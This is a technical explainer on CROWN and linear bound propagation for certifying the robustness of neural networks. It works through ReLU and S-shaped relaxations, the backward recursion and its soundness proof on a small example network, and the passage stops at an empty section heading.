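# CROWN and linear bound propagation for neural network verification

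## What does it mean to certify a network's output?

CROWN is a method for proving limits on a neural network's output when its input may lie anywhere within a specified set. Zhang, Weng and colleagues introduced it in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018). It generalises Fast-Lin, which much the same group had presented in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018). Both methods replace each of the network's nonlinear operations with two straight lines, one below it and one above, and carry these lines through the network to get numerical limits on the output. This technique is usually called linear bound propagation, and the wider family is called linear relaxation-based perturbation analysis (LiRPA).

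Certification research grew out of work on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. An attack algorithm can search for such inputs, but a failed search doesn't prove that none exist. Certification means proving that none do. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows an image of a handwritten eight on which a standard attack, with 200 steps and 10 random restarts, found no error. Exhaustive search over the same small set of changes found a version that the network read as a two.

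### The network, the input set and the margin

A feedforward network passes its input x through a series of layers. With z⁽⁰⁾ = x, layer k multiplies the previous layer's values by a weight matrix W⁽ᵏ⁾ and adds a bias vector b⁽ᵏ⁾:

y⁽ᵏ⁾ = W⁽ᵏ⁾ z⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ᵏ⁾

The entries of y⁽ᵏ⁾ are the pre-activations, one for each neuron in the layer. Applying an activation function σ to each entry gives the post-activations z⁽ᵏ⁾ = σ(y⁽ᵏ⁾). In a ReLU (rectified linear unit) network, σ(y) = max(0, y), which keeps positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer has no activation function, so its pre-activations are the network's output. A classifier outputs one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score.

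A small network will serve as the running example. It has two inputs, one hidden layer of three neurons and two outputs, f and g:

- y1 = x1 + x2 + 1
- y2 = x1 + 2
- y3 = x1 − x2 − 1
- f = ReLU(y1) − ReLU(y2)
- g = ReLU(y1) − ReLU(y3)

The input (x1, x2) may lie anywhere in the square [−1, 1]². Over that square, y1 ranges from −1 to 3, y2 from 1 to 3, and y3 from −3 to 1. These limits are the pre-activation bounds, l and u. The second neuron is stable because y2 is always at least 1, so the neuron is on for every allowed input. The other two neurons are unstable because l < 0 < u, so some inputs in the square turn them on and others turn them off.

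The square [−1, 1]² is an example of the input set that most of this literature uses, the ℓp ball of radius ε around a given input x₀, which contains every x with ‖x − x₀‖ₚ ≤ ε. With p = ∞, each coordinate may change by up to ε, so the square is the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1 around the origin. With p = 2, the Euclidean length of the change may not exceed ε, and with p = 1, the sum of the absolute changes may not exceed ε. Other sets are possible. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which presented an early exact verifier, used a range of distances, angles and speeds as the input set for prototype networks for a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. One property it tested was that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching.

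To certify a classifier's output, we bound the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus that of another class. If a proof shows that the margin stays above zero over the whole ball, the network never predicts the other class there. For example, suppose f and g are the scores of two classes. At the origin, y1 = 1, y2 = 2 and y3 = −1, so f = −1 and g = 1, and the network predicts the class with score g by a margin of 2.

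The minimum adversarial distortion, r₀, is the smallest distance the input must move before the margin falls to zero. In the example, g − f = ReLU(y2) − ReLU(y3), because ReLU(y1) cancels. As long as both coordinates stay strictly within 2 of the origin, this difference equals x1 + 2 when y3 is negative and x2 + 3 when y3 is positive, and both are above zero. At (−2, 0) the scores tie. If a tie counts as a lost prediction, r₀ is exactly 2 in the ℓ∞ norm.

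Such a calculation is infeasible by hand for a real network, and usually by computer too. A verifier can instead compute a certified radius, the largest perturbation size for which it proves that the prediction cannot change. Fast-Lin finds this radius by binary search. It picks an ε, computes a lower bound on the margin, then enlarges ε if the bound is positive and shrinks it if not. The certified radius is at most r₀, and any adversarial example that an attack finds is at least r₀ away from the input. On a toy digit classifier with 20 neurons per layer, Weng and colleagues report average ℓ∞ values of 0.031 for Fast-Lin's certificate, 0.078 for the exact distortion and 0.081 for the best attack. The attack was nearly exact, while the certificate was too small by a factor of about 2.5.

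### Sound, complete and incomplete verifiers

A sound verifier never certifies a false property. All the methods in this report aim at soundness, but they differ in whether they can prove every true property. Given enough time, a complete verifier either proves the property or finds an input that violates it. An incomplete verifier may stop without an answer because its bound on the output is too loose to prove a true property, so its failure does not show whether the network is robust.

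In the example, a complete verifier can find the true range of f by splitting on the one unstable neuron that feeds into f.

- If y1 ≥ 0, then f = (x1 + x2 + 1) − (x1 + 2) = x2 − 1, which lies between −2 and 0.
- If y1 ≤ 0, then f = −(x1 + 2). Here x1 can be at most 0, since x1 + x2 ≤ −1, so f lies between −2 and −1.

Together the two cases give [−2, 0], and both endpoints are reached. Each case is a linear problem and easy to solve, but the number of cases doubles with every unstable neuron and can reach 2ⁿ for n of them. Katz and colleagues prove their method complete by this argument, splitting every ReLU and then solving what is left. In practice the method delays splitting, and they found that it could ignore many of the ReLUs.

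An exact solver may not finish in the time allowed. Gowal and colleagues gave one ten minutes per image, then used a looser linear program if it ran out of time. If that also failed to verify the image, they counted it as attackable. Their verified error rates may therefore be too high, but never too low.

### Why exact answers are expensive

Deciding whether some input in the set leads to a forbidden output is NP-complete for ReLU networks. A violating input is quick to check once found, but a general method that always finds one in polynomial time, if one exists, would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast algorithm. A certificate shows the reverse, that every input is safe, and deciding whether this is true is coNP-complete.

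Katz and colleagues argued for NP-completeness by translating 3-SAT into a network. A 3-SAT instance is a list of clauses, each with three true-or-false variables or their negations, and the task is to choose values that satisfy every clause. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a neuron computes a clause as

1 − max(0, 1 − (q1 + q2 + q3)),

which is 1 if at least one q is 1 and 0 if none is. Negation is 1 − q. Adding up the clause values and asking for a total equal to the number of clauses completes the translation. What remains is to stop the real-valued inputs from taking values such as 0.3.

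The original proof that verification is NP-complete had a gap, which Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*. The construction meant to force inputs close to 0 or 1 also allowed other values, so they replaced it with ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. The proof that the problem is in NP was also incomplete, because nobody had shown that a violating input can be written down briefly. They avoided this question by guessing which linear piece of its activation function each neuron uses, which leaves only a linear program to solve. The difficulty comes from these guesses, so the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit. A stable neuron needs no guess.

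Restricting the architecture helps little. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem stays NP-hard with a single hidden layer and one output, and also when the weights and biases take only three values, one negative, one positive and zero. Deep networks are hard to verify even when they are narrow. According to *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026), deciding whether the output stays at or above ½ is already coNP-complete for networks with one input in [0, 1] and layers of four neurons.

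A verifier could certify a radius r smaller than the exact radius r₀, with a guarantee on the approximation ratio α = r₀/r. Weng and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm achieves a ratio of (1 − o(1)) ln n for the ℓ1 norm, where n is the number of neurons and o(1) is a term that vanishes as n grows. At n = 10,000, ln n is about 9.2.

The proof starts from set cover, the problem of finding the fewest sets in a collection that together contain all n elements. The network has one input per set and one hidden node per element.

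1. Raising an input from 0 to 1 selects that set and costs 1 in ℓ1 distance.
2. A hidden node switches on when some selected set contains its element.
3. The output becomes positive only when every hidden node is on.

The smallest ℓ1 perturbation that flips the output then equals the size of the smallest set cover, which earlier work had shown is hard to approximate within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n. A further construction handles fractional inputs with negligible loss. In the proof, n counts the elements of the universe, but the real-valued network also needs a node for each set and neurons to compute maxima and minima. If n counts neurons instead, the bound should still grow logarithmically, since the network is only polynomially larger, but the constant in front of ln n seems less certain than the theorem's wording suggests.

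These worst-case results are about networks built to be difficult, and a trained network may be much easier to verify. Reluplex was still slow in practice. Zhang and colleagues note that it could take several hours on one example for a network with 300 neurons, and Weng and colleagues could run it on digit classifiers only when they had fewer than 100 neurons. Because of the worst-case results, fast incomplete verifiers have no useful guarantee of tightness that covers all networks, so the tightness of their bounds has to be measured.

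### Interval bounds, and what they lose

The simplest incomplete verifier is interval bound propagation (IBP), which passes only a lower and an upper bound for each neuron from layer to layer. For a linear layer, Gowal and colleagues store each interval as a centre μ and a radius r. The new centre is Wμ + b and the new radius is |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. For an increasing activation function such as ReLU, IBP applies the function to both ends of the interval. IBP takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network.

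On the example square both inputs have centre 0 and radius 1. So y1 has centre 1 and radius 2, which gives [−1, 3], and the same rule gives [1, 3] for y2 and [−3, 1] for y3. These ranges are exact. After the ReLUs, z1 lies in [0, 3] and z2 in [1, 3]. Subtracting intervals pairs the smallest z1 with the largest z2, and then the reverse:

0 − 3 ≤ f ≤ 3 − 1, or f ∈ [−3, 2].

The true range is [−2, 0], so the interval is two and a half times as wide as it needs to be. A user trying to prove f ≤ 1 would get no verdict, even though f never exceeds 0.

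All of the loss of precision comes from the subtraction. For f to reach 2, z1 would have to be 3, which requires x1 = 1, and z2 would have to be 1, which requires x1 = −1, so no single input can do both. Reducing each neuron to two numbers discards the fact that y1 and y2 rise and fall together with x1.

Part of this loss is easy to avoid by merging the subtraction in the margin g − f into the last layer before bounding anything, as both Gowal and colleagues and Weng and colleagues do. Intervals put g in [−1, 3], so bounding the two scores separately gives a margin of at least −1 − 2 = −3. With the merged layer, the z1 terms cancel, and the margin z2 − z3 is at least 1 − 1 = 0. The true minimum over the square is 1, so even the merged bound fails to certify the whole square, and its gap to the true minimum widens as the ball grows. For a radius ε between ½ and 2, the merged bound equals (2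 − ε) − (2ε − 1) = 3 − 3ε, which reaches zero at ε = 1. The true distortion is 2, so intervals certify radii only up to half the true value, on a network with just three hidden neurons.

Training can make interval bounds tight. Gowal and colleagues put the interval bound into the training loss and raised ε gradually. On handwritten digits with ε = 0.3, the verified error rate fell to 8.05%, against 19.32% for the best earlier method. That is a strong result for so crude a bound, but it depends on being free to choose the weights. Interval bounds are often too loose to prove anything of interest about a network already trained in the ordinary way, and the remedy is a tighter bound. Linear bounds keep x1 and x2 as variables through the network, so the x1 in y1 and the x1 in y2 can at least partly cancel.

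## How can two straight lines bound a neuron?

CROWN needs its two straight lines only for the activation functions, because weights and biases are already linear and a linear bound passes through them exactly. For each neuron's activation function σ, the lines satisfy

a_L·y + b_L ≤ σ(y) ≤ a_U·y + b_U for every y in [l, u]

This pair of lines is called a linear relaxation of σ. The lines only have to enclose σ between the neuron's pre-activation bounds l and u, and a narrower range usually lets them fit more closely. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) extends the definition to operations with several inputs by replacing the slopes with matrices of coefficients. Max-pooling, for example, requires this more general form.

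### The three cases of a ReLU

How well two lines can fit a ReLU depends on the signs of l and u.

- If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always on and ReLU(y) = y. The line y serves as both bounds, with no error.
- If u ≤ 0, the neuron is always off and ReLU(y) = 0. The constant 0 serves as both bounds, again with no error.
- If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable. Its graph bends at y = 0, inside the range, and no single line fits it.

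An upper line for an unstable neuron must be at least 0 at y = l and at least u at y = u. The lowest line that meets both conditions passes through the points (l, 0) and (u, u):

upper line = u(y − l)/(u − l)

The upper line is the chord joining the points of the ReLU graph at the two ends of the input range. ReLU is convex, so its graph never rises above this chord within the range, which makes the chord a valid upper bound. It is also the tightest one, because any other valid upper line is at least as high at both ends and therefore at every point in between.

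The lower line can be αy for any slope α from 0 to 1, whatever l and u are. It never rises above the ReLU for positive y because α ≤ 1, or for negative y because α ≥ 0. From here on, α always means this slope. Slopes outside this interval never give a tighter bound. A line steeper than 1 must not exceed the ReLU at y = u, so it lies below the line y everywhere else in the range. Similarly, a line with a negative slope must not exceed 0 at y = l, so it lies below the constant 0 everywhere else.

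No α between 0 and 1 is best everywhere, because a larger α raises the line for positive y and lowers it for negative y. A linear program can avoid the choice by keeping both extreme lines, 0 and y. Together with the upper line, they enclose the triangle relaxation, the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU's graph between l and u. Linear bound propagation uses a single line whenever it needs a lower bound on a neuron, so it has to choose one α, but it doesn't need a linear programming solver. Restricting each neuron to two lines makes this faster procedure possible, according to *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (Kern, Antal and colleagues, 2026).

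### Fast-Lin's slope and CROWN's slope

Fast-Lin sets α = u/(u − l), the slope of the upper line, which makes the two lines parallel. Weng and colleagues chose this slope for computational efficiency. When the slopes agree, the upper and lower bounds on the network's output have the same coefficients on the input and differ only in their constant terms, so the program computes one coefficient matrix instead of two. The vertical gap between the lines is u|l|/(u − l) throughout the range.

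CROWN lets the two slopes differ. Zhang and colleagues set α = 1 if u ≥ |l| and α = 0 otherwise, because this minimizes the area between the lower line and the ReLU. Since α has no effect on the upper line, the same choice minimizes the area between the two lines, which is easy to work out. The area under the upper line is a triangle with base u − l and height u. Subtracting the integral of αy from l to u gives

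area = u(u − l)/2 − α(u² − l²)/2 = (u − l)(u − α(u + l))/2

The area changes linearly with α, so it is smallest at α = 0 or α = 1. If u + l is positive, the area shrinks as α grows, so the best choice is α = 1, which gives an area of (u − l)|l|/2. If u + l is negative, the best choice is α = 0, which gives an area of (u − l)u/2. If u + l is zero, every α gives the same area, and the rule's use of α = 1 is only a convention.

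Fast-Lin's parallel lines enclose an area of u|l|, which is 2M/(M + m) times CROWN's area, where M is the larger of u and |l| and m is the smaller. This ratio is 1 when the range is symmetric around zero and approaches 2 when nearly all of it lies on one side, so CROWN's rule helps most with neurons that are almost stable.

In the running example, the two rules give these lines:

| Neuron | l, u | Upper line | Fast-Lin's lower line | CROWN's lower line | Area, Fast-Lin | Area, CROWN |
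|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | −1, 3 | 0.75y1 + 0.75 | 0.75y1 | y1 | 3 | 2 |
| y2 | 1, 3 | y2 | y2 | y2 | 0 | 0 |
| y3 | −3, 1 | 0.25y3 + 0.75 | 0.25y3 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

Since y1's range is mostly positive, CROWN uses y1 itself as the lower bound, as if the neuron were always on. Since y3's range is mostly negative, CROWN uses zero as the lower bound, as if the neuron were always off. The areas between the upper and lower bounds are equal for the two neurons because their ranges are mirror images.

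DeepPoly, a verifier from another research group, uses a similar slope rule. According to *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), both CROWN and DeepPoly gave tighter results than Fast-Lin.

### A smaller area can give a worse bound

The area between the lines measures how well they fit one neuron, but a verifier needs a tight bound on the network's output. The lines with the smallest area can give a looser output bound than other lines, as the running example shows.

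To bound g = ReLU(y1) − ReLU(y3) from below, replace ReLU(y1) with its lower line and ReLU(y3) with its upper line:

g ≥ αy1 − 0.25y3 − 0.75

Substituting y1 = x1 + x2 + 1 and y3 = x1 − x2 − 1 turns the right-hand side into

(α − 0.25)x1 + (α + 0.25)x2 + α − 0.5

On the square [−1, 1]², the linear lower bound on g has a minimum of −0.75 − |α − 0.25|. The best slope is α = 0.25, which gives g ≥ −0.75, while the true minimum of g is 0. Fast-Lin's slope of 0.75 gives g ≥ −1.25. CROWN's slope of 1 minimizes the area between the two lines but gives the loosest bound, g ≥ −1.5. Plain interval arithmetic gives a tighter bound of −1, even though it ignores how the neurons depend on x1 and x2.

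The result is the opposite for f = ReLU(y1) − ReLU(y2). The second neuron is stable, so f ≥ αy1 − y2, whose minimum over the square is α − 3. CROWN's slope of 1 gives −2, the exact minimum of f. Fast-Lin's slope gives −2.25, and a slope of 0 gives −3.

The best lower slope for y1 is therefore 1 when bounding f and 0.25 when bounding g. A rule based only on l and u cannot choose both, because the best slope depends on how the rest of the network combines the neurons. CROWN's rule is a sensible default that takes almost no computation, but it is not guaranteed to improve the output bound. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) describes a later method that treats every α as an adjustable parameter and uses gradient ascent to improve the output bound.

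### Chords and tangents for S-shaped functions

Fast-Lin covers only ReLU networks. CROWN works for any activation function that two lines can enclose, and Zhang and colleagues worked out the lines for tanh, the sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ʸ) and arctan. All three are S-shaped, convex (bending upwards) for negative y and concave (bending downwards) for positive y.

If the whole range lies on one side of zero, the lines are easy to find. On the positive side the curve is concave, so the chord between its end points lies below it and can be the lower line. Any tangent, a line that touches the curve at a point and has the curve's slope there, lies above it and can be the upper line. On the negative side the curve is convex, so the chord can be the upper line and any tangent can be the lower line.

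If the range spans zero, the chord may cut through the curve. Suppose the hidden neurons of the example used tanh instead of ReLU and y1 still ranged from −1 to 3. At y = 1, the chord from (−1, −0.762) to (3, 0.995) has a height of 0.117, while tanh(1) is 0.762, so the chord is not an upper bound.

CROWN instead fixes one end of the upper line at the left end point (l, σ(l)) and gives the line just enough slope to clear the curve. The slope needed to clear the curve at a point y is

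s(y) = (σ(y) − σ(l))/(y − l)

As y moves right from l, s(y) rises to a maximum at some point d > 0 and then falls. At the maximum the line is tangent to the curve, so d satisfies σ′(d) = s(d), where σ′ is the slope of σ. If d lies inside the range, the upper line is the tangent at d. If d lies at or beyond u, the largest slope within the range is s(u), so the chord is a valid upper line. *Certified but Private* (2026), a paper on certifying a network without revealing its weights, gives the same procedure and proves that the equation has only one solution, under an assumption about the curve's shape.

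The equation has no simple formula for its solution, but a binary search finds it quickly, because σ′(y) is larger than s(y) before d and smaller after it. In the tanh example:

1. At y = 0.4, the curve's slope is 0.856 and s is 0.815, so d is further right.
2. At y = 0.5, the curve's slope is 0.786 and s is 0.816, so d is further left.
3. Repeated halving leads to d ≈ 0.458, with a slope of 0.816.

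The upper line is about 0.816y + 0.055. For the lower line, the same procedure starts from the right end point (3, 0.995) and finds a tangent point on the negative side at y = −0.970, which gives the line 0.439y − 0.323.

Binary search only approximates the touching point d. A tangent taken slightly to the right of d is higher at the left end of the range, l, and remains a valid upper bound, but one taken to the left of d drops below the curve near l and would make the verifier unsound. An implementation should therefore use the right end of the final search interval for the upper line and the left end for the lower line.

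The same fact means that CROWN's upper line is only one of many valid ones. Every tangent at d or to its right is valid, much as every α from 0 to 1 is valid for a ReLU. The area under a straight line equals the width of the range times the line's height at the midpoint, so the upper lines can be compared by their heights there. In the example the midpoint is y = 1, where no upper line can go below tanh(1) = 0.762. The tangent at y = 1 reaches that height, while CROWN's line, which passes through the left end point, has a height of 0.871. With the lower line given earlier, the tangent at the midpoint encloses an area of 2.58, against 3.02 for CROWN's line. So the original rule for S-shaped functions doesn't minimize the area, although the rule for ReLU does.

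### One recipe for any curve

Kern and colleagues propose a general method called SLiR, which starts from the slope. For any slope m, the lowest valid upper line with that slope is my + b, where

b = max over y in [l, u] of σ(y) − my

The method slides a line of fixed slope up or down until it just touches the curve. The lower line uses a minimum instead of the maximum. For an unstable ReLU and a line with slope between 0 and 1, this minimum is always 0, so the line passes through the origin.

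For sigmoid and tanh, the maximum difference between the curve and a line of slope m takes only a few evaluations to find, because it occurs either at an end of the range or where the curve's slope equals m. For tanh, the slope equals m at the inverse tanh of ±√(1 − m). With m = 0.42 and the range [−1, 3], these points are approximately −1 and 1. The difference tanh(y) − 0.42y is largest at y = 1, where it is 0.342, so the upper line 0.42y + 0.342 is again the tangent at the midpoint. *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification* (2024) gives an explicit formula for the sigmoid that converts a slope directly into the matching intercept.

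Kern and colleagues prove that each range has an interval of useful slopes, and that for any slope outside it, some other line is strictly better inside the range. For an unstable ReLU's lower line, the interval is always [0, 1]. For other functions, it differs from neuron to neuron and can be much narrower. In one of their examples, the useful slopes for the function 1 − exp(−eˣ) run only from 0.0571 to 0.1248 on the range shown.

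They also tested whether minimizing the area is a good way to choose starting lines, using 100 images of handwritten digits with ε = 8/255 and networks with six layers of 500 neurons. The area-minimizing lines certified 16 images for the tanh network and 29 for the sigmoid network. The starting lines of α-CROWN, the version of CROWN that tunes its slopes, certified 10 and 27. Tuning both sets of lines removed nearly all of the advantage. The area-minimizing method then certified 21 images for tanh, against 20 for α-CROWN, and both certified 33 for sigmoid. Finding the area-minimizing lines took about 200 seconds in total, against less than 20 for α-CROWN's starting lines.

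The choice of lines matters much more for functions that have no ready-made rule. For example, α-CROWN breaks Mish, x·tanh(ln(1 + eˣ)), into elementary operations and encloses each one separately, and the errors add up. On a four-layer convolutional network for handwritten digits, α-CROWN certified none of 100 images before tuning and 6 afterwards. SLiR, which encloses the whole function at once, certified 63 before any tuning. An attack failed to find adversarial examples for 92 of the images, so no sound method could have certified more.

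Other work tunes the touching point instead of the slope. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) does this for the sine function, using a binary search to find how far the point can move before the line stops being valid.

All of these lines depend on l and u. For a ReLU with the range [−c, c], the area between the lines is c², so doubling the range quadruples the area. With infinite bounds, even the tightest relaxation of a sigmoid only shows that its output lies between 0 and 1. In the running example, the bounds on y1 and y3 are exact because these neurons are in the first layer. In deeper layers, l and u are computed from earlier relaxations, so loose lines early in the network lead to looser lines later.

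### Quadratic bounds

CROWN also has a variant that replaces a line with a parabola, ηy² + ay + b, where η controls the curvature. A parabola can follow the bend of a ReLU more closely. On the range [−c, c], the curve y(y + c)/(2c) is a valid lower bound that leaves an area of c²/6 below the ReLU, against c²/2 for any straight line αy. The resulting bound on the output is harder to minimize, because it contains each neuron's squared pre-activation with a coefficient equal to η times the neuron's outgoing weight. If any coefficient is negative, the problem may not be convex, and a search can get stuck in a local minimum. To avoid this when bounding an output from below, Zhang and colleagues use parabolas with η > 0 as lower bounds for positive weights and straight lines as upper bounds for negative weights. For an upper bound on the output the signs reverse, with parabolas for the negative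 weights and straight lines for the positive ones. Projected gradient descent, which steps downhill and moves back into the allowed set after each step, then solves the problem, usually within a few iterations. In a two-layer network, the bound is a quadratic function of the input, and the search runs directly over the ball around x₀. In a deeper network, it is a quadratic function of the outputs of an earlier hidden layer. Carrying it back further would require bounding products of neuron outputs, so the method instead lets those outputs vary independently within their intervals, which loosens the bound as it does in interval methods. Zhang and colleagues report results for the quadratic variant only on two-layer networks.

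## How are the lines carried back to the input?

The two lines for a neuron bound its post-activation in terms of its own pre-activation, which is several layers away from the input. CROWN therefore works backwards from the output. It writes the output as a linear expression in the last hidden layer's post-activations and replaces each post-activation with one of its two lines. It then replaces each pre-activation with its definition in terms of the layer before, and repeats both replacements until only the input x is left. This works because, as *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* points out, a linear combination of linear bounds is again a linear bound. The verifier only has to keep a coefficient matrix A and a vector of constants d, however deep the network is.

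### The backward recursion

A has one row for each output and one column for each neuron in the layer that the pass has reached. For an upper bound on the output of a network with m layers, the steps are:

1. Start from the last layer. The output is exactly W⁽ᵐ⁾z⁽ᵐ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ᵐ⁾, so A = W⁽ᵐ⁾ and d = b⁽ᵐ⁾.
2. Go back through the neurons of layer k. Split A into A⁺, which keeps the positive entries and has zeros elsewhere, and A⁻, which keeps the negative ones. Then update d first and A second:
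   - d ← d + A⁺b_U⁽ᵏ⁾ + A⁻b_L⁽ᵏ⁾
   - A ← A⁺diag(a_U⁽ᵏ⁾) + A⁻diag(a_L⁽ᵏ⁾)
3. Go back through the weights of layer k:
   - d ← d + A b⁽ᵏ⁾
   - A ← A W⁽ᵏ⁾
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for k = m − 1, m − 2 and so on down to 1. The upper bound on the output is then Ax + d.

Here a_U⁽ᵏ⁾ and b_U⁽ᵏ⁾ are the slopes and intercepts of layer k's upper lines, a_L⁽ᵏ⁾ and b_L⁽ᵏ⁾ are those of the lower lines, and b⁽ᵏ⁾ without a subscript is the layer's bias. The matrix diag(a) has the entries of a on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

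Step 2 is the only step that approximates. If a neuron's coefficient is positive, the expression grows with the neuron's post-activation, so an upper bound uses the upper line. If the coefficient is negative, the upper bound uses the lower line, because multiplying by a negative number reverses an inequality. For a lower bound on the output, the only change is that the two lines are swapped.

Zhang and colleagues write each line as a slope times (y + β) instead of a slope times y plus an intercept. The two forms are equivalent, but β becomes very large when the slope is close to zero, so they advise computing the intercept directly then. They also assume that no slope is negative, to keep the presentation simple. The recursion doesn't need this assumption, because the choice of line depends on the sign of the coefficient in A, not of the slope.

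### The bounds on f

In the running example, f = ReLU(y1) − ReLU(y2), so its row of A starts as (1, −1, 0) and its constant as 0. The first neuron is unstable with range [−1, 3], and the second is always on. Leaving the lower slope α of the first neuron open, the two passes give:

| Stage | Lower bound on f | Upper bound on f |
|---|---|---|
| Start | z1 − z2 | z1 − z2 |
| After the neurons | αy1 − y2 | 0.75y1 − y2 + 0.75 |
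| After the weights | (α − 1)x1 + αx2 + α − 2 | −0.25x1 + 0.75x2 − 0.5 |
| Worst case over the square | α − 3 | 0.5 |

The last row comes from setting each input to −1 or 1, whichever makes the bound worse. The lower bound is −2.25 with Fast-Lin's slope and −2 with CROWN's, as before. The upper bound is 0.5 with both. So CROWN encloses f in [−2, 0.5], while intervals give [−3, 2]. The true range is [−2, 0].

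The gain comes from combining the x1 terms before taking a worst case. In the upper bound, x1 has a coefficient of 0.75 through y1 and −1 through y2. These add up to −0.25, so moving x1 across its whole range changes the bound by only 0.5. Interval arithmetic bounds z1 and z2 separately, so it misses this cancellation. In general, it adds the absolute values of the coefficients on the different paths from an input, while the backward pass adds the coefficients first and then takes the absolute value of the sum. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) finds the same difference in networks without activation functions. The tightest box around the output and the box from layer-by-layer intervals have the same centre, and their widths differ mainly in where the absolute value of the weights is taken.

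The remaining error of 0.5 in the upper bound comes from the relaxation of y1. The upper bound peaks at x = (−1, 1), where y1 = 1. At that point the upper line equals 1.5, the ReLU equals 1, and f equals 0.

Interval arithmetic can still give a tighter bound than CROWN when a relaxation is loose, as it did for the lower bound on g. There CROWN used the line y1 as the lower bound on ReLU(y1). This line equals −1 at x = (−1, −1), although a ReLU is never negative. Interval arithmetic uses zero as the lower bound. Both methods give sound bounds, so a verifier can compute both and keep the tighter one.

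### Coefficients add up before the line is chosen

With one hidden layer, the sign that decides between the lines is just the sign of an output weight. In a deeper network it is the sign of the accumulated coefficient, which can differ from the sign of any single weight. To see this, add a second hidden layer to the example, with pre-activations p = f + 1 and q = g, and let the new output be h = ReLU(p) − ReLU(q). Running the recursion on p and q with CROWN's slopes gives the ranges [−1, 1.5] and [−1.5, 3]. A lower bound on h then takes four steps:

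1. The coefficient of ReLU(p) is positive, and its lower line is p. The coefficient of ReLU(q) is negative, and its upper line is (2/3)q + 1. So h ≥ p − (2/3)q − 1.
2. Substituting p = z1 − z2 + 1 and q = z1 − z3 gives h ≥ (1/3)z1 − z2 + (2/3)z3.
3. The coefficients of z1 and z3 are positive, so both need lower lines, which are y1 and 0. The second neuron is stable. So h ≥ (1/3)y1 − y2.
4. Substituting the inputs gives h ≥ −(2/3)x1 + (1/3)x2 − 5/3.

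The minimum over the square is −8/3, or about −2.67. The true minimum of h is −2, and intervals give −3.

The third neuron enters q with a weight of −1, but q itself has a negative coefficient by then, so z3 gets a positive coefficient. The first neuron contributes to h along two paths, with a coefficient of 1 through p and −2/3 through q. Because the pass adds these before choosing a line, z1 needs only its lower line, with a coefficient of 1/3. If the verifier had bounded the two paths separately, it would have used the lower line for one and the upper line for the other, and the gap between the lines would have loosened the bound. *Improving the Tightness of Convex Relaxation Bounds for Training Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (2020) gives the practical reason for working backwards, which is that the right line for a neuron depends on the product of all the linear operations after it,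 and a pass from the output builds up that product without repeating any work.

### The theorem and its proof

Zhang and colleagues state the result for any ℓp ball with p ≥ 1. Suppose that every hidden neuron's pre-activation stays between its bounds l and u for all x in the ball, and that its two lines enclose the activation function between l and u. Then the recursion produces two linear functions of x such that

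A_L x + d_L ≤ f(x) ≤ A_U x + d_U for every x in the ball

where f(x) now stands for the whole output vector and the inequalities hold entry by entry.

The proof is an induction over the layers, from the last to the first. *Certified but Private* arranges it around two statements that alternate, and this makes it short. For the upper bound they are, for every x in the ball:

- Z(k): f(x) ≤ A z⁽ᵏ⁾ + d
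- Y(k): f(x) ≤ A y⁽ᵏ⁾ + d

**Base case.** Step 1 of the recursion makes Z(m − 1) true, with equality, because the last layer is linear.

**From Z(k) to Y(k).** For any x in the ball, any output j and any neuron i in layer k, the neuron contributes A_ji σ(y_i) to the bound. By assumption, y_i lies between its l and u, so σ(y_i) lies between the lower and upper lines at y_i. The contribution is therefore at most A_ji times the upper line if A_ji is positive or zero, and at most A_ji times the lower line if A_ji is negative. Adding these inequalities over all neurons gives a new bound that is linear in y⁽ᵏ⁾, with the coefficients and constant computed in step 2.

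Substituting W⁽ᵏ⁾z⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ᵏ⁾ for y⁽ᵏ⁾ rewrites the bound in terms of z⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾. The two expressions are equal, so the bound's value doesn't change. Step 3 collects the new coefficients and constant.

After layer 1, the backward pass gives an upper bound on the output that is linear in z⁽⁰⁾. Since z⁽⁰⁾ = x, this is the upper bound in the theorem. Reversing the inequalities and exchanging the upper and lower lines gives the lower bound.

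The induction requires only that l and u be valid over the input set, so the same proof covers input sets other than the ball. To compute l and u for a deeper layer, the verifier applies the theorem to that layer as if it were the output, and therefore has to process the layers in order.

The proof also shows where the bounds can become loose. Substituting weights and passing through a stable ReLU are both exact, so if every ReLU is stable, the upper and lower bounds equal the network's output. Each unstable neuron with a nonzero coefficient can loosen the bound, and no later step of the pass recovers the lost tightness.

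Each step depends only on the one before, so a checker can verify the steps one at a time. PANDA, the system in *Certified but Private*, uses this by committing cryptographically to every intermediate A and d and then proving that each update is correct. However, the theorem assumes exact arithmetic, while PANDA rounds its numbers to integers. Its developers measured the effect of the rounding but did not prove a limit on it. *TorchLean* (2026), a formalization of neural networks in the proof assistant Lean, includes a backward pass of the same kind. It describes its interval propagation as proved sound but does not describe the backward pass that way.

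### Why CROWN needs two coefficient matrices

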